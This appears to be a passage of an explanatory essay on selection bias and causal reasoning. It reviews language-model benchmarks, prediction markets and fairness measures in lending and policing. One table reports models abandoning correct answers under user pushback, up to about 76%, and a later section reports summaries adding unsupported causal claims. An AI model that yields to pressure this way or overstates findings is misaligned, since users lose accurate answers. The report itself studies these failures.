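*CausalT5k* also includes claims that rest on sound evidence, such as a randomised trial. In a set of 50 sound and 50 unsound claims, Claude Haiku 3.5 rejected 48 of the unsound ones but accepted only 20 of the sound ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rejected every unsound claim and accepted 30 sound ones, while GPT-5.2 accepted 45. GPT-4 Turbo, which is older than the other three models, made no mistakes.

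Haiku rejected, for example, the claim that striking a match caused it to light, because oxygen and the right chemicals in the match head were also necessary. That is true, but a cause doesn't have to be the only thing an outcome depends on. As this example shows, these figures are only loosely related to over-correction as defined here, because they count rejections of sound claims for any reason. Nobody has reported how many of those rejections were based on selection.

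A model may answer correctly and then change its answer later in the conversation. On 304 scenarios, the researchers let each model answer and then pressured it to change its answer.

| Model | Right at first | Right after pressure | Right answers abandoned | Wrong answers corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62% | 87% | 21% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88% | 85% | 13% | 65% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98% | 62% | 38% | 33% |
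| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97% | 27% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 82% | 21% | 76% | 5% |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 corrected 100% of its initial mistakes, but there were only about ten, and it also reversed three quarters of its correct answers. It seems mostly to have changed its answers whether or not they were right. GPT-3.5 also corrected all of its initial mistakes, about 116, but it kept four fifths of its correct answers and ended up with the best score of the five.

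The clinic's manager might well object, "But the patients on the drug clearly did worse." A test with a single question would miss how the model responds. Models that keep the right answer may need a second matched test, in which the user pushes back on both the February and the April replies with the same words.

### Two causes of one effect

Psychologists have a more direct way to test how people reason about colliders. They describe two independent causes of one effect and ask how likely one cause is, given information about the other variables. In one story, big cities and low interest in religion each raise social mobility. The reader learns that a society has high mobility and big cities, then rates from 0 to 100 how likely it is that interest in religion is low.

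If the effect is known to be present, learning that one cause is present should make the other less likely, because the first already accounts for the effect. Psychologists call this explaining away. By the same reasoning, if a car won't start and its tank is full, a flat battery is more likely. If nobody knows whether the effect is present, learning about one cause should not change the probability of the other.

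*Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (Dettki, Lake and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' answers to 11 questions of this sort with those of 48 students. GPT-4o explained away most strongly, followed by Claude 3 Opus and then the students. GPT-3.5 and Gemini-Pro wrongly judged one cause more likely when the other was present. When they had no information about the effect, they did this even more than people do. GPT-4o made a small error in the opposite direction, judging one cause slightly less likely when the other was present, even when the effect was unknown. This would happen if GPT-4o applied to all cases a pattern that holds only when the effect is present, but its background knowledge of the topics could also explain the error.

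A larger study, *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?* (Dettki, Wu and Rehder, 2026), has since tested more than 20 models. It measured explaining away as how much less likely the first cause was judged to be when the second cause was present than when it was absent, with the effect present in both cases. The difference was about 10 points for people and much larger for most models. Most models also treated the causes as independent when the effect was unknown.

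A larger gap isn't necessarily a better answer, because the stories don't state how strong the causes are. The researchers described each set of judgments with a formula,

P(effect | C1, C2) = 1 − (1 − b) × (1 − m1)^C1 × (1 − m2)^C2

where C1 and C2 are 1 if a cause is present and 0 if it is absent, m1 and m2 are the strengths of the causes, and b is the chance that something unmentioned produces the effect. Suppose each cause is present half the time. If both strengths are 1 and b is 0, the formula describes the firm that hired on either of two strengths, where the gap was 50 points. If all three numbers are 0.5 instead, the two probabilities are 60% and 54%, and the correct gap is only 6 points.

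Someone who thinks other causes are at work should explain away less. By this formula, people allowed more for unmentioned causes than most models did, which largely treated the stated causes as the only ones. That may account for some of the difference in explaining away, although earlier research also found that people often explain away less than they should. Dettki and colleagues point out that the prompts never said whether to consider unmentioned causes.

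Some versions of the test also added irrelevant text to the stories, such as a sentence about interest rates in a story on another subject. With this text added, many models explained away less and treated the causes as independent less reliably. Asking for step-by-step reasoning mostly restored the earlier pattern. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave almost the same pattern of answers in all eight versions of the test, with and without familiar names, irrelevant text and step-by-step reasoning.

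These results suggest that many models can work out what a collider does to the probabilities among selected cases. They could still mistake the selection condition for a cause when giving advice. For example, a model could correctly infer that a colleague who interviewed badly probably has a strong test score, and then advise the firm against interview coaching. None of the 11 questions covers what would happen if someone changed one of the causes. The tendency to treat the stated causes as the only ones might also make a model less likely to ask about a filter the user hasn't mentioned, but these studies didn't test that.

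### Causes seen in data that show none

People sometimes believe that one thing causes another even when the data show no association between them. A patient takes a pill, feels better and credits the pill, without asking how many people got better without it. Psychologists call this a causal illusion, and they test for it with lists of cases in which the outcome is equally common with and without the supposed cause. For example, 40 of 100 patients might recover with a pill and 40 of 100 without it.

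In *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,000 such lists about medical treatments, each with 20 to 100 patients. They asked three models to rate each treatment from 0 (not effective) to 100 (totally effective) and ran every list ten times.

| Model | Average rating | Ratings of exactly 0 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 75.7 | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% |
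| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% |

Invented names, such as "Glimber medicine", did not lower the ratings and may have raised them slightly. This counts against the idea that the models were only repeating what they had learned about familiar treatments.

Counting every rating above 0 as an illusion is strict, however. The models may avoid the ends of a scale, as Carro and colleagues note, and a cautious reader of 20 cases might give a low rating above 0 because so few cases can't rule out a small effect. Neither reason easily explains an average of 75.7, since the instructions described 50 as "quite effective". But the researchers didn't test any lists in which the treatment worked, so we can't tell from their results whether the ratings rise when the evidence improves. They also didn't give people the same task for comparison.

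The lists include both patients who took the treatment and patients who didn't, so the model isn't reading a filtered pattern as a cause, but the error might have a similar origin. A model that attends mainly to the patients who took the pill and recovered would be applying its own selection condition, and would then attribute their recovery to the pill. Varying the number of recoveries in each group separately would show whether this happens.

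### Older benchmarks and newer models

Corr2Cause, by Zhijing Jin and colleagues, is one of two earlier benchmarks behind much of the pessimism about language models and causation. It describes which variables in a small system are correlated and asks whether a causal claim follows. Suppose A and C are correlated, B and C are correlated, and A and B are not. If nothing outside the system affects any of them and no effects cancel out exactly, C must be a common effect of A and B. Carro and her co-authors describe the models' performance as close to random. Jin's team then trained models on such questions, which raised their scores. But the trained models failed when the team reworded the questions or renamed the variables, apparently because they had learned the phrasing more than how to work out the answers.

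CLadder, the benchmark that Yu and Zhou used for their experiment with neutral names, contains about 10,000 questions. Its questions about selection are verbal puzzles that state all the probabilities. According to Du and colleagues, Corr2Cause doesn't cover selection at all. Results on these benchmarks therefore provide little evidence about how models handle a selection condition in real data.

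Newer models do far better on plainly worded causal questions. In *ACED*, Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) let models investigate simulated systems by requesting data and running experiments. One set of yes-or-no questions states exactly which relationship to check. Nine of the 17 models answered at least 96% of these correctly in at least one of three set-ups, while GPT-4o, from 2024, reached 84% at best. Without any data, the models scored about 50%. Corr2Cause asks different questions and gives models only a written description, but the general claim that language models can't distinguish correlation from causation is now out of date.

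### Repairing a system when the records are filtered

The harder part of *ACED* is closer to giving advice. A simulated greenhouse, data centre or hospital ward has started to perform badly. The model has about 25 controls and 15 experiments with which to find the cause, and then recommends a fix. A simulator applies the recommendation and compares the expected result with that of the best fix it knows:

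score = (result with the recommended fix − result with no fix) / (result with the best fix − result with no fix)

A fix passes if it scores at least 0.9. In one greenhouse, the right irrigation setting raises the yield of a typical unit from about 690 to about 1,040 grams per square metre a week, so a fix would have to raise it to roughly 1,005 to pass.

In one of the nine kinds of system, a filter decides which units appear in the everyday records. Correlations in those records can then point to the wrong control, so the model needs to compare the results of its own experiments instead. The table gives the share of systems that three leading models fixed, for this kind and four others.

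| What makes the system hard | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter on the records | 58% | 56% | 50% |
| A confounded signal that looks like a cause | 53% | 61% | 61% |
| A correlation that points the wrong way | 38% | 56% | 39% |
| A control that improves the reported figure but not the real result | 72% | 78% | 72% |
| Two separate causes that both need fixing | 2% | 6% | 0% |

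The figures for Claude Opus 5.5 come from 60 systems of each kind. The other two models were each tested on only six of each kind, three times per system, so differences of a few points between them mean little.

These results, the most recent to include selection, suggest that filtered records are neither trivial nor unusually hard for current models. They don't show how often the filter misled a model, because a model can also fail by setting the right control to the wrong level. Chen and colleagues traced what the models tried across all nine kinds of system. The two GPT-6 models tested the right controls in the helpful direction in almost 90% of systems, but tried a working fix in only about half. Their failed recommendations most often lacked a second control or the right level. Claude Opus 5.5 tested the right controls in the helpful direction in only 44% of systems, so misleading records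 may have affected it more.

Chen and colleagues also wrote a simple program that ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and searches for the best level. It fixed 51% of the systems, while the best model, GPT-6 Astra, fixed 53%. A correlation from filtered records can be a good reason to try something, and using it is a confusion only when someone recommends a change based on the correlation alone.

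When a model had already run a working fix, it went on to recommend one in 95% of cases. Models did much worse in *CausalT5k*, where they often ignored flaws they had just described. The tasks differ too much for a fair comparison, but an experiment provides a number for what happens under an intervention, while a warning about selection only removes a reason to trust the existing number. The clinic's manager, who has one table and wants an answer today, can give a model only the warning.

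### How close the tests come to the confusion

A direct test would need a selection condition, sound claims for comparison, and a request for a decision. Each published test lacks at least one of these.

| Test | Does it involve selection? | Does it include sound claims or real effects? | What does the model produce? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkson task in CausalPitfalls | Yes | No | An analysis |
| *CausalT5k* | In some scenarios | Yes | A verdict with reasons |
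| Judgments about two causes | Yes, when the effect is known | Not as claims to judge | A probability |
| Causal illusions | No | No | A rating |
| Corr2Cause | No | Yes | A verdict |
| Repair tasks in *ACED* | In one of nine kinds of system | Yes | A recommended fix |

The Berkson task and the repair tasks provide the most direct evidence. In the first, older models rarely gave a complete account of a collider, and in the second, leading models from 2026 recommended a working fix in a little over half of the systems with filtered records. Neither compares the same problem with and without the selection condition, so they don't show how much of the failure the condition caused. The results on two causes of one effect and on plainly worded causal questions concern abilities that a model needs to avoid the confusion, but a model that has them may not use them when someone asks for advice. The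 results on causal illusions and Corr2Cause are evidence about causal reasoning in general.

Some of the missing figures would be easy to obtain. *CausalT5k* labels every scenario by type, so anyone who reruns the benchmark could report the selection types separately, along with how often models wrongly attribute a sound result to selection. *ACED* could go further because its simulator controls everything about a system. Running each system twice, with and without the filter on its records, would create a matched pair in which a model has to act on its answer.

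## How to check advice on policy

Outside a simulator, people who advise governments and companies can rarely see unfiltered records. Their evidence often covers only the cases that turned out well, such as firms that grew or schools at the top of a league table.

Suppose 1,000 firms start up in the same year. Of the 800 that borrow heavily, 24 grow large. Of the other 200, 16 grow large. A consultant who interviews only the 40 large firms finds that 60% of them borrowed heavily, and a language model given that figure might advise a new firm to do the same. But only 3% of the heavy borrowers grew large, compared with 8% of the others. The 60% is high mostly because 80% of all the firms borrowed heavily, just as most successful job-seekers in the earlier example had sent mass applications because most job-seekers did.

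It would also be a mistake to advise against borrowing because 3% is less than 8%. Firms with strong early sales can pay their own way, so fewer of them borrow, and they are more likely to grow anyway. The same totals could break down like this:

| Early sales | Borrowed heavily and grew large | Did not borrow heavily and grew large |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 9 of 50 (18%) | 15 of 100 (15%) |
| Weak | 15 of 750 (2%) | 1 of 100 (1%) |
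| All firms | 24 of 800 (3%) | 16 of 200 (8%) |

If a much larger sample showed the same proportions, ruling out chance, and early sales were the only common cause of borrowing and growth, then borrowing would help. Strong sellers make up 15% of all firms, so 0.15 × 18% + 0.85 × 2% = 4.4% of firms would grow large if every firm borrowed heavily, and 0.15 × 15% + 0.85 × 1% = 3.1% would if none did. If each firm had instead decided by tossing a coin weighted towards borrowing, the growth rates of 3% with heavy borrowing and 8% without it would show that borrowing does harm. Counting all 1,000 firms exposes the flaw in the consultant's argument, but it doesn't settle whether a new firm should borrow.

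The table also omits what happened to the 776 heavy borrowers that didn't grow large. If many of them went bankrupt, a firm might reasonably turn down a loan even if borrowing raised its chance of growing large.

### Filters on firms, schools and cities

Survivorship bias comes from studying only the cases that passed some test. *The Gold in Bias* (2026) gives the example of software startups that are still in business. The test can also be a good result that was due to luck. Suppose every pupil in a country has a 50% chance of passing an exam, whichever school they attend. At least 70% of candidates will pass about one year in 50 at a school with 25 candidates, but almost never at a school with 400. A ministry that visits only schools with pass rates above 70% will therefore find that they are all small, and a model that reads the ministry's notes might recommend breaking up large schools.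 If the ministry also visited the schools where fewer than 30% passed, it would find that those are small too.

Before-and-after figures don't remove the problem if the outcome affects which cases stay in the data. Suppose 40 cities introduce free buses. Over three years, trade in the centre rises by 6% in half of them and falls by 6% in the other half, for reasons unrelated to buses. The cities where trade fell then scrap the scheme. A survey of the cities that still have free buses will find that trade rose by 6% in every one, although the average change across all 40 was zero.

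A model's advice may also reflect a selection effect that the user never mentioned, because people write more about successes than failures. *Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (2026) cites evidence that models tend to favour shares in large companies when given conflicting evidence, and suggests that survivorship bias in the training text can produce such preferences. This preference could have other causes, such as ordinary caution.

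*LLMs Have Made Failure Worth Publishing* (2026) proposes giving models the starting details of 200–500 completed clinical trials and asking how likely each was to succeed. The paper predicts that models will be too optimistic about the trials that failed. But almost any forecaster would look too optimistic if assessed only on failed trials, since even a well-judged 30% chance of success looks too high once we know the trial failed. A fairer test would compare the average forecast for all the trials with the share that succeeded.

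### Causal wording in research and summaries

Advice on policy often relies on published research, which may already describe an association as a cause. Calvin Isch, Timothy Dörr and colleagues measured how common this is in a study published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 and described by Silicon Canals. They examined 194,631 social science articles that relied only on cross-sectional data, which is collected at one point in time, with no random assignment and no record of what came first. In 46.3% of the articles, the title or abstract used causal language about the results. The rate rose from about 20% in 2000 to over 60% in 2024, when it was 84% in business research.

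Isch and colleagues left out studies whose designs can support causal claims, so the 46.3% isn't an error rate for social science as a whole. A language model classified the articles, and when two of the researchers checked a sample from prestigious journals, only 68% were strictly cross-sectional. Some of the causal claims may therefore have had better support than the classification implies.

The team also recruited 1,105 American adults with university degrees. Most of them read one of four versions of a real abstract and then summarised the study in their own words. GPT-4.1 summarised the same versions. The table shows how many summaries made a causal claim.

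| Version of the abstract | People | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with causal wording | 71.3% | 99.3% |
| Original, plus a note that the study alone can't establish cause | 64.2% | 41.7% |
| Original, plus the note and critical feedback labelled "AI" | 59.4% | 30.3% |
| Rewritten without causal wording | 49.6% | 89.8% |

The warning changed GPT-4.1's summaries much more than the rewriting did. For people, the rewriting worked better, and the effect of the warning alone could have been chance. GPT-4.1 usually put a causal claim into its summary even when the abstract made none. A model may therefore lose the careful wording of the original, so someone who asks it to summarise a study should tell it what kind of study it is.

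Readers were less willing to say that a study provided causal evidence after any of the three changes, although on average they still leaned towards agreeing. But the researchers found no significant difference between the versions when they asked whether changing one factor would change the other, which is the question a policymaker has to answer. Readers may also pay little attention to fine differences in wording, since *Correlation or causation?* (Busch, 2026) reports similar rates of agreement with "link", "increases risk" and "causes".

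In a follow-up, GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4, DeepSeek Chat-V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 each summarised 100 articles using four different prompts. When the prompt asked for plain language or for an article's real-world significance, every model made unhedged causal claims more often than the articles' abstracts did. According to the study's own abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Overreaching causal language in the social sciences*, summaries sometimes dropped hedges and added causal claims where the articles had described only associations. A prompt asking for caution reduced causal language in every model except GPT-4.1, and the rate across all five averaged 5.0%.

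The caution prompt is easy to add, but because all the articles were cross-sectional, this experiment can't show whether it causes over-correction. Asking for accuracy isn't a substitute, because in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025), a prompt that stressed accuracy nearly doubled the odds that a summary would generalise too far. The same study gives an example of a summary turning a finding into advice. The results in one abstract were presented as support for using the Mediterranean diet for certain heart patients, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that the diet "should be considered as a preferred dietary approach".

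An earlier experiment found the same tendency in headlines. Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), in *Are UFOs Driving Innovation?*, gave three models 100 abstracts about absurd correlations and asked for a news headline for each. GPT-4o mini wrote causal headlines for 35% of them and Gemini 1.5 Pro for 34%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the lowest rate, close to the 22% that an earlier study had found in press releases written by people. Some of the headlines were probably jokes, such as "Balloon Boy Meme Blows Up Fiji's Wind Power", so the rates may be a poor guide to how the models would handle a serious study. All three models wrote more causal headlines when the user's request implied that the link was causal. On its project page, the University of Pennsylvania's *Narrative License*, Isch's team similarly warns that models may summarise the same paper differently depending on what the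 user believes.

### Matching opinions without predicting effects

Policymakers can also ask a model to simulate how the public would respond to a policy. Researchers often check such simulations against real surveys, but a simulation can closely match a survey and still get the policy's effect wrong. If 40% of people get vaccinated without a payment and 45% do with one, a model that predicts 42% for both groups is within three points of each figure but predicts that the payment has no effect.

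Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, tested this with data from an experiment on 59,508 people in 62 countries. The original researchers had randomly assigned each person to one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or to none. Li and Ji gave three small models, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku, a profile of each participant and asked for that person's answers. The models' average for belief in climate change was within one point of the real average on a 100-point scale, but their estimates of how much the messages and exercises changed people's answers and actions were off by an average of about nine points.

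Simple regressions were off by only about four points, but they had an advantage because Li and Ji fitted them to real answers from people who had received each message. The measured effects are also noisy because an average country had only about 80 people per group, so even a perfect forecast would have shown some error. Changing the prompts to show the models real answers from six similar people improved their match with the survey, but it raised Claude 3 Haiku's error in forecasting the effects on action from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Someone who chose prompts by how well the simulation matched the survey could therefore end up with worse forecasts of a policy's effects.

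The models also exaggerated how closely people's actions match their beliefs. The experiment measured action on climate change by having people do a tedious task to get trees planted. Among the real participants, the correlation between belief in climate change and action was only 0.11. In GPT-4o mini's simulations it was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model reasoned from each person's values to their behaviour. A government relying on these simulations might pay for a persuasion campaign that changed opinions but not behaviour.

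Training a model on data from the trial itself doesn't necessarily help. Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues studied two trials that encouraged people to get a Covid-19 vaccine in *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions* (2026). In Sweden, a payment of 200 kronor raised vaccination by 4.7 percentage points among the participants set aside for checking forecasts. Four models trained on related trials and surveys predicted effects of 45, 20, 8 and −5 points. Batistoni and colleagues then trained the released models on a pilot made up of a fifth of the trial's participants. These models predicted vaccination rates to within sampling error, but they predicted a payment effect of 1.6–2.8 points, close to the 1.6 points seen in the pilot. Across both trials, these models' errors were no larger than chance alone could produce, but the same was true of a forecast that none of the treatments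 had an effect.

More capable models do much better when asked directly for the effect. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave models the plans for economics studies whose results came out after the models' training data ended. Nearly all of the studies were randomised. Half of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts were within 0.053 standard deviations of the reported result, compared with 0.082 when the average effect in the other papers was used as the forecast. (A standard deviation measures how widely an outcome varies between people.) Most of the models also judged their own uncertainty well, as the results fell inside their 80% ranges 75–83% of the time.

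Vivalt's findings rule out the general claim that language models can't predict the effects of policies. They don't contradict the other two studies, which used older or smaller models and had them simulate individual people. Vivalt's questions also specified the outcome, the people and the comparison group, which left a model little room to answer a question about association instead. Vivalt notes that the sample is itself selected, since it includes only studies with detailed plans and results that could be matched to them, which may be the easiest to forecast. Models tended to do better when the plans were longer, and a one-line request from a minister's office contains much less information than such a plan.

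### "If the city adopts the policy"

A forecast that begins "if policy X is adopted" can be accurate without giving the effect of adopting X. *Conditional prediction markets are evidential not causal* imagines a law about clothing that a president will sign only if sales of Crocs shoes are already booming. High sales are then more likely if the president signs, even if the law doesn't affect them. Signing is evidence of the boom, so "if the law passes" is a selection condition that picks out futures in which sales were already booming.

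The most careful debate about this has been over prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay $1 if some event happens. In a conditional market, the organisers cancel all trades and return the money unless a stated condition is met. The economist Robin Hanson proposed using such markets to make decisions, a system he calls futarchy. A city could run one market on its future income if it builds a tram and another on its income if it doesn't, then choose the option whose market has the higher price.

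The blogger Dynomight objects in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that these prices estimate P(outcome | decision), while the city needs P(outcome | do(decision)). For example, a company's share price might be lower in the market where the board fires the chief executive, even if a replacement would do better, because the firing could reveal that the board is hostile to the company in other ways.

Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives an example with made-up numbers. Before an election there is a 25% chance that somebody strikes oil, which would add 5 percentage points to economic growth. Whether or not that happens, growth will be 3 points higher under the Democrats than under the Republicans. Without oil, each party has an even chance of winning, but with oil, voters feel prosperous and re-elect the Republicans 90% of the time. A Republican win therefore makes oil more likely to have been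 found (37.5%, against 6.25% after a Democratic win), and traders should take this into account:

gap between the two markets = 3 − 5 × (0.375 − 0.0625) ≈ 1.4 points

So the markets show less than half of the true 3-point difference. If oil added 12 points to growth instead of 5, the gap would be 3 − 12 × 0.3125 = −0.75, and the markets would favour the party whose policies were worse for growth.

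The post suggests asking traders today to predict what the two prices will be on the day before the election. By then everyone will know about the oil, and in this example the expected gap is exactly 3 points. The method fails if something still hidden on that day affects both the vote and the economy.

Hanson accepts that prices can be biased but thinks good design can usually prevent it. In *Decision Selection Bias*, on Overcoming Bias, he argues that the conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information the prices don't include. This is close to the condition described earlier, that nothing affecting the outcome should also affect who gets the treatment. He therefore suggests letting insiders trade, announcing when the decision will be made, or letting the market decide directly.

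Dynomight replies that letting the market decide doesn't solve the problem, and gives an example with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of always landing heads, and otherwise always lands tails. Traders buy contracts that pay $1 if a coin lands heads. The organisers flip the coin with the higher price and cancel trades on the other. Suppose everyone will learn which kind of coin B is before trading closes. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and buyers will get their money back. If it always lands heads, they will get $1. Early buyers have almost nothing to lose, so they will pay far more than 59 cents for B, although A is the better choice for anyone who has to pick a coin now.

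Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, agrees that taking such prices at face value would be a mistake. He says the bias arises when information comes out after traders set prices but before somebody decides. If the timing of the decision is uncertain, he would run new markets just before each possible decision time, with "wait" as a third option. He has also suggested rejecting 5% of accepted proposals at random to show what happens without them. As a reader pointed out, this seems to require a market on only the random rejections, because most rejected proposals would still be ones that traders disliked.

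Formal work supports making policy choices partly at random. *Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast can give forecasters a reason to misreport their beliefs. Giving every option some chance of being chosen, and adjusting the payments to match, can restore the incentive to be honest. The drawback is that the city must sometimes build a tram when the forecasts favor not building it.

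Hanson and Dynomight disagree less than their titles suggest. Both accept that the price in a conditional prediction market can differ from the effect of the decision, and Dynomight still wants more of these markets, with their prices read as cautiously as any other observational statistic. Hanson's remedies depend on controlling how the decision is made, which someone asking a language model for a forecast usually can't do. If cities tend to introduce congestion charges when their centres are already thriving, a model asked "If our city introduces a charge, what will happen to trade?" may correctly forecast growth that the charge didn't cause. It is safer to ask the model for two forecasts, one with the charge and one without, and to have it suppose that a coin toss decides whether the charge is introduced and that everything else about the city is as it is today.

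### Questions to put to a recommendation

Suppose a model advises, "The ten cities that revived their centres fastest all built trams, so yours should too." Three questions condensed from the six-step procedure help to check advice like this.

One check is to identify which cases the sample leaves out. In the tram example, these are all the cities that didn't revive quickly, with or without a tram. Asking the model to list some failures may help, but its training text may contain few of them. A list drawn up before anyone knew the results is better, such as all the cities that applied for tram funding in a given year.

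A reader can check the advice by asking what happened to those who tried the same policy and failed. Ten revivals among 12 cities with trams would be impressive, but ten among 60 might be no better than the record of cities without trams. How badly the others failed also matters, since a city left with heavy debts has lost more than one whose centre stayed quiet.

When a model advises a city on whether to build a tram, it should compare that city with a tram to the same city without one, and explain why the evidence supports that comparison. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) uses a prompt that could be adapted for this. The model has to list the causal channels and confounders before it answers what would have happened to an outcome if a country had not introduced a policy. A good reply might cite cities that won or lost tram funding by lottery. If the winners' city centres recovered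 more often than the losers', and the comparison includes every city in the draw, the evidence supports building the tram, and dismissing that advice as survivorship bias would be an over-correction.

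## How to check advice on fairness

Nobody can randomly assign people a race or sex, so advice on whether a bank, university or police force treats two groups fairly usually relies on records of past decisions. The common measures of fairness are rates calculated from these records, and most count only some of the people involved.

### Fairness measures as conditional rates

Suppose a bank receives 1,000 loan applications from each of two groups. In group A, 800 applicants would repay a loan, and in group B, 500 would. The bank's test doesn't use group membership. It approves 80% of the applicants who would repay and 20% of those who wouldn't.

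| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, out of all applicants | 680 of 1,000 (68%) | 500 of 1,000 (50%) |
| Approved, out of those who would repay | 640 of 800 (80%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |
| Repaid, out of those approved | 640 of 680 (94%) | 400 of 500 (80%) |

Demographic parity requires the two groups to have equal rates in the top row. Equal opportunity requires equal rates in the middle row, P(approved | would repay), which counts only people who would repay. Predictive parity requires equal rates in the bottom row, P(would repay | approved), which counts only people who got a loan. The bank's decisions meet the second standard and fail the other two because each row has a different selection condition.

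Belonging to a group has no effect on the bank's decisions here, since the bank would have treated every applicant the same way if it had thought they came from the other group. None of these rates measures that effect. A language model that saw only the bottom row might conclude that the bank is too lenient with group B and advise a stricter test for that group. That test would treat the groups unequally and turn away more people in group B who would have repaid. The table also can't show why fewer people in group B would repay. The cause could be discrimination elsewhere, for example by employers.

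### Force per stop

The problem is harder when the step that creates the records may be unfair. In *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) examined studies that use records of police stops to look for racial bias in the use of force. The figures below are invented to illustrate their argument. Police see 1,000 people from each group, 100 over serious matters and 900 over minor ones.

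| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Serious matters | Stop 100, use force on 40 | Stop 100, use force on 50 |
| Minor matters | Stop nobody | Stop 300, use force on 45 |
| Force per stop | 40 of 100 (40%) | 95 of 400 (24%) |
| Force per person seen | 40 of 1,000 (4%) | 95 of 1,000 (9.5%) |

Police treat group B worse than group A in both kinds of case, but someone who has only the stop records would think that police treat group A more harshly. The 300 extra stops of group B are over minor matters, where force is less common, so they lower group B's rate of force per stop.

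If police had treated group B as they treat group A, they would have used force on 40 people instead of 95. The other 55 experienced force because of their group, which is 13.75% of group B's stops. Knox and colleagues give a formula for this figure:

effect per stop = (force rate in B's stops − force rate in A's stops) + ρ × force rate in A's stops

= (0.2375 − 0.40) + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.1375

Here ρ is the share of group B's stops that police would not have made if the person had belonged to group A (300 of 400). The formula assumes that police encounter the two groups in comparable circumstances, record every use of force, and never stop someone from group A whom they would have ignored if that person had belonged to group B. We can't determine ρ from the stop records, since almost any value is compatible with them.

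Knox and colleagues applied their method to about 5 million stops by New York police between 2003 and 2013, using an estimate of ρ from earlier research. An analysis that assumed no bias in who was stopped implied that police had handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic people because of racial bias. The corrected estimate was about 56,000. In a later *Corrigendum*, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo revisited a table of estimates that depends on ρ, so there is reason for some caution about the exact totals.

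Better data would remove the need to guess ρ. If traffic cameras or officers' body cameras counted everyone the police saw, an analyst could compare force per person seen. In the example, the difference is 9.5% − 4% = 5.5 percentage points.

### The dispute over stop and arrest records

*A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination* (Gaebler, Cai and colleagues, 2020) argues that records created by a biased step can still reveal bias in a later step. Its main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of people the police have arrested and decides whom to charge. The arrests may have been discriminatory, but they happened before the prosecutor saw any file. We can therefore ask how the prosecutor's decisions would change if somebody altered the race stated in the files.

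An analyst can answer this question from arrest records under a condition that Gaebler and colleagues call subset ignorability. Among arrested people whose recorded details match, the prosecutor must have been equally inclined to charge those described as Black and those described as white if all of them had been described as the same race. This is plausible if the analyst has everything the prosecutor read. It could fail if the prosecutor also saw witness statements that the analyst lacks, and such statements were more common in one group's cases.

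Their method also needs people from both groups in each kind of case. In the policing example, an analyst who knew how serious each stop was would find that police used force in 50% of group B's serious stops and 40% of group A's, which is the right comparison. But police stopped nobody in group A over a minor matter, so the analyst would have nothing to compare with group B's 300 minor stops.

Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020) reply in *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* that this condition is unrealistic for police force. An officer's suspicion, which is rarely recorded, can affect both the stop and the use of force. The condition would then hold only if separate biases cancelled exactly. Suppose officers stop white people only for assault but stop minorities for assault or jaywalking, and never single out white people. The condition would require officers to be as violent towards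 jaywalkers as towards people committing assault.

Knox and colleagues accept that the condition holds if nothing unrecorded affects both decisions, which is possible when a prosecutor works only from a written file. Gaebler and colleagues accept that discrimination is hard to isolate when one officer makes both decisions. So the criticism of stop records is largely valid for studies of police use of force, but it doesn't discredit every study that starts from arrests.

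The two sides also measure different things. A study of charging decisions doesn't count the harm to someone who would not have been arrested if white. Gaebler and colleagues point out that any starting point leaves something out, because earlier decisions determine who reaches it. Even a count of everyone the police see leaves out the decision about where to patrol. If heavier patrols meant that police saw 2,000 people from group B instead of 1,000, then at the same rates they would use force on 190 people instead of 95, but force per person seen would still be 9.5%.

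Stop records can also exaggerate discrimination. *bias both ways* gives a hypothetical example with equal numbers of encounters with two types of officer. Diligent officers make many stops and seldom use force, while lazy ones make few stops but are often violent towards minorities. The records show force in 300 of 800 minority stops and 60 of 600 other stops, a gap of 27.5 points. The true effect of race on force among people who were stopped is 25 points, or 26 if we also count stops that would not have happened, so a language model that has learned to answer "stop records understate bias" would be wrong here. The records exaggerate the effect because the lazy officers make half of the discriminatory stops but only a sixth of the stops that would have happened anyway. Knox and colleagues rule out this possibility by assuming that discriminatory stops are no more likely to lead to force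 than the others.

### Admissions at Berkeley

A university's overall admission figures can suggest discrimination that the figures for each department don't show. In 1973, the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44% of the men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the women. *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions* (Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell, 1975) found that women had mostly applied to departments that rejected most applicants of either sex. Of 85 departments, only four admitted significantly fewer women than expected, and six admitted significantly fewer men.

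| | Men admitted | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|
| Department A | 512 of 825 (62%) | 89 of 108 (82%) |
| Department F | 22 of 373 (6%) | 24 of 341 (7%) |
| Both | 534 of 1,198 (45%) | 113 of 449 (25%) |

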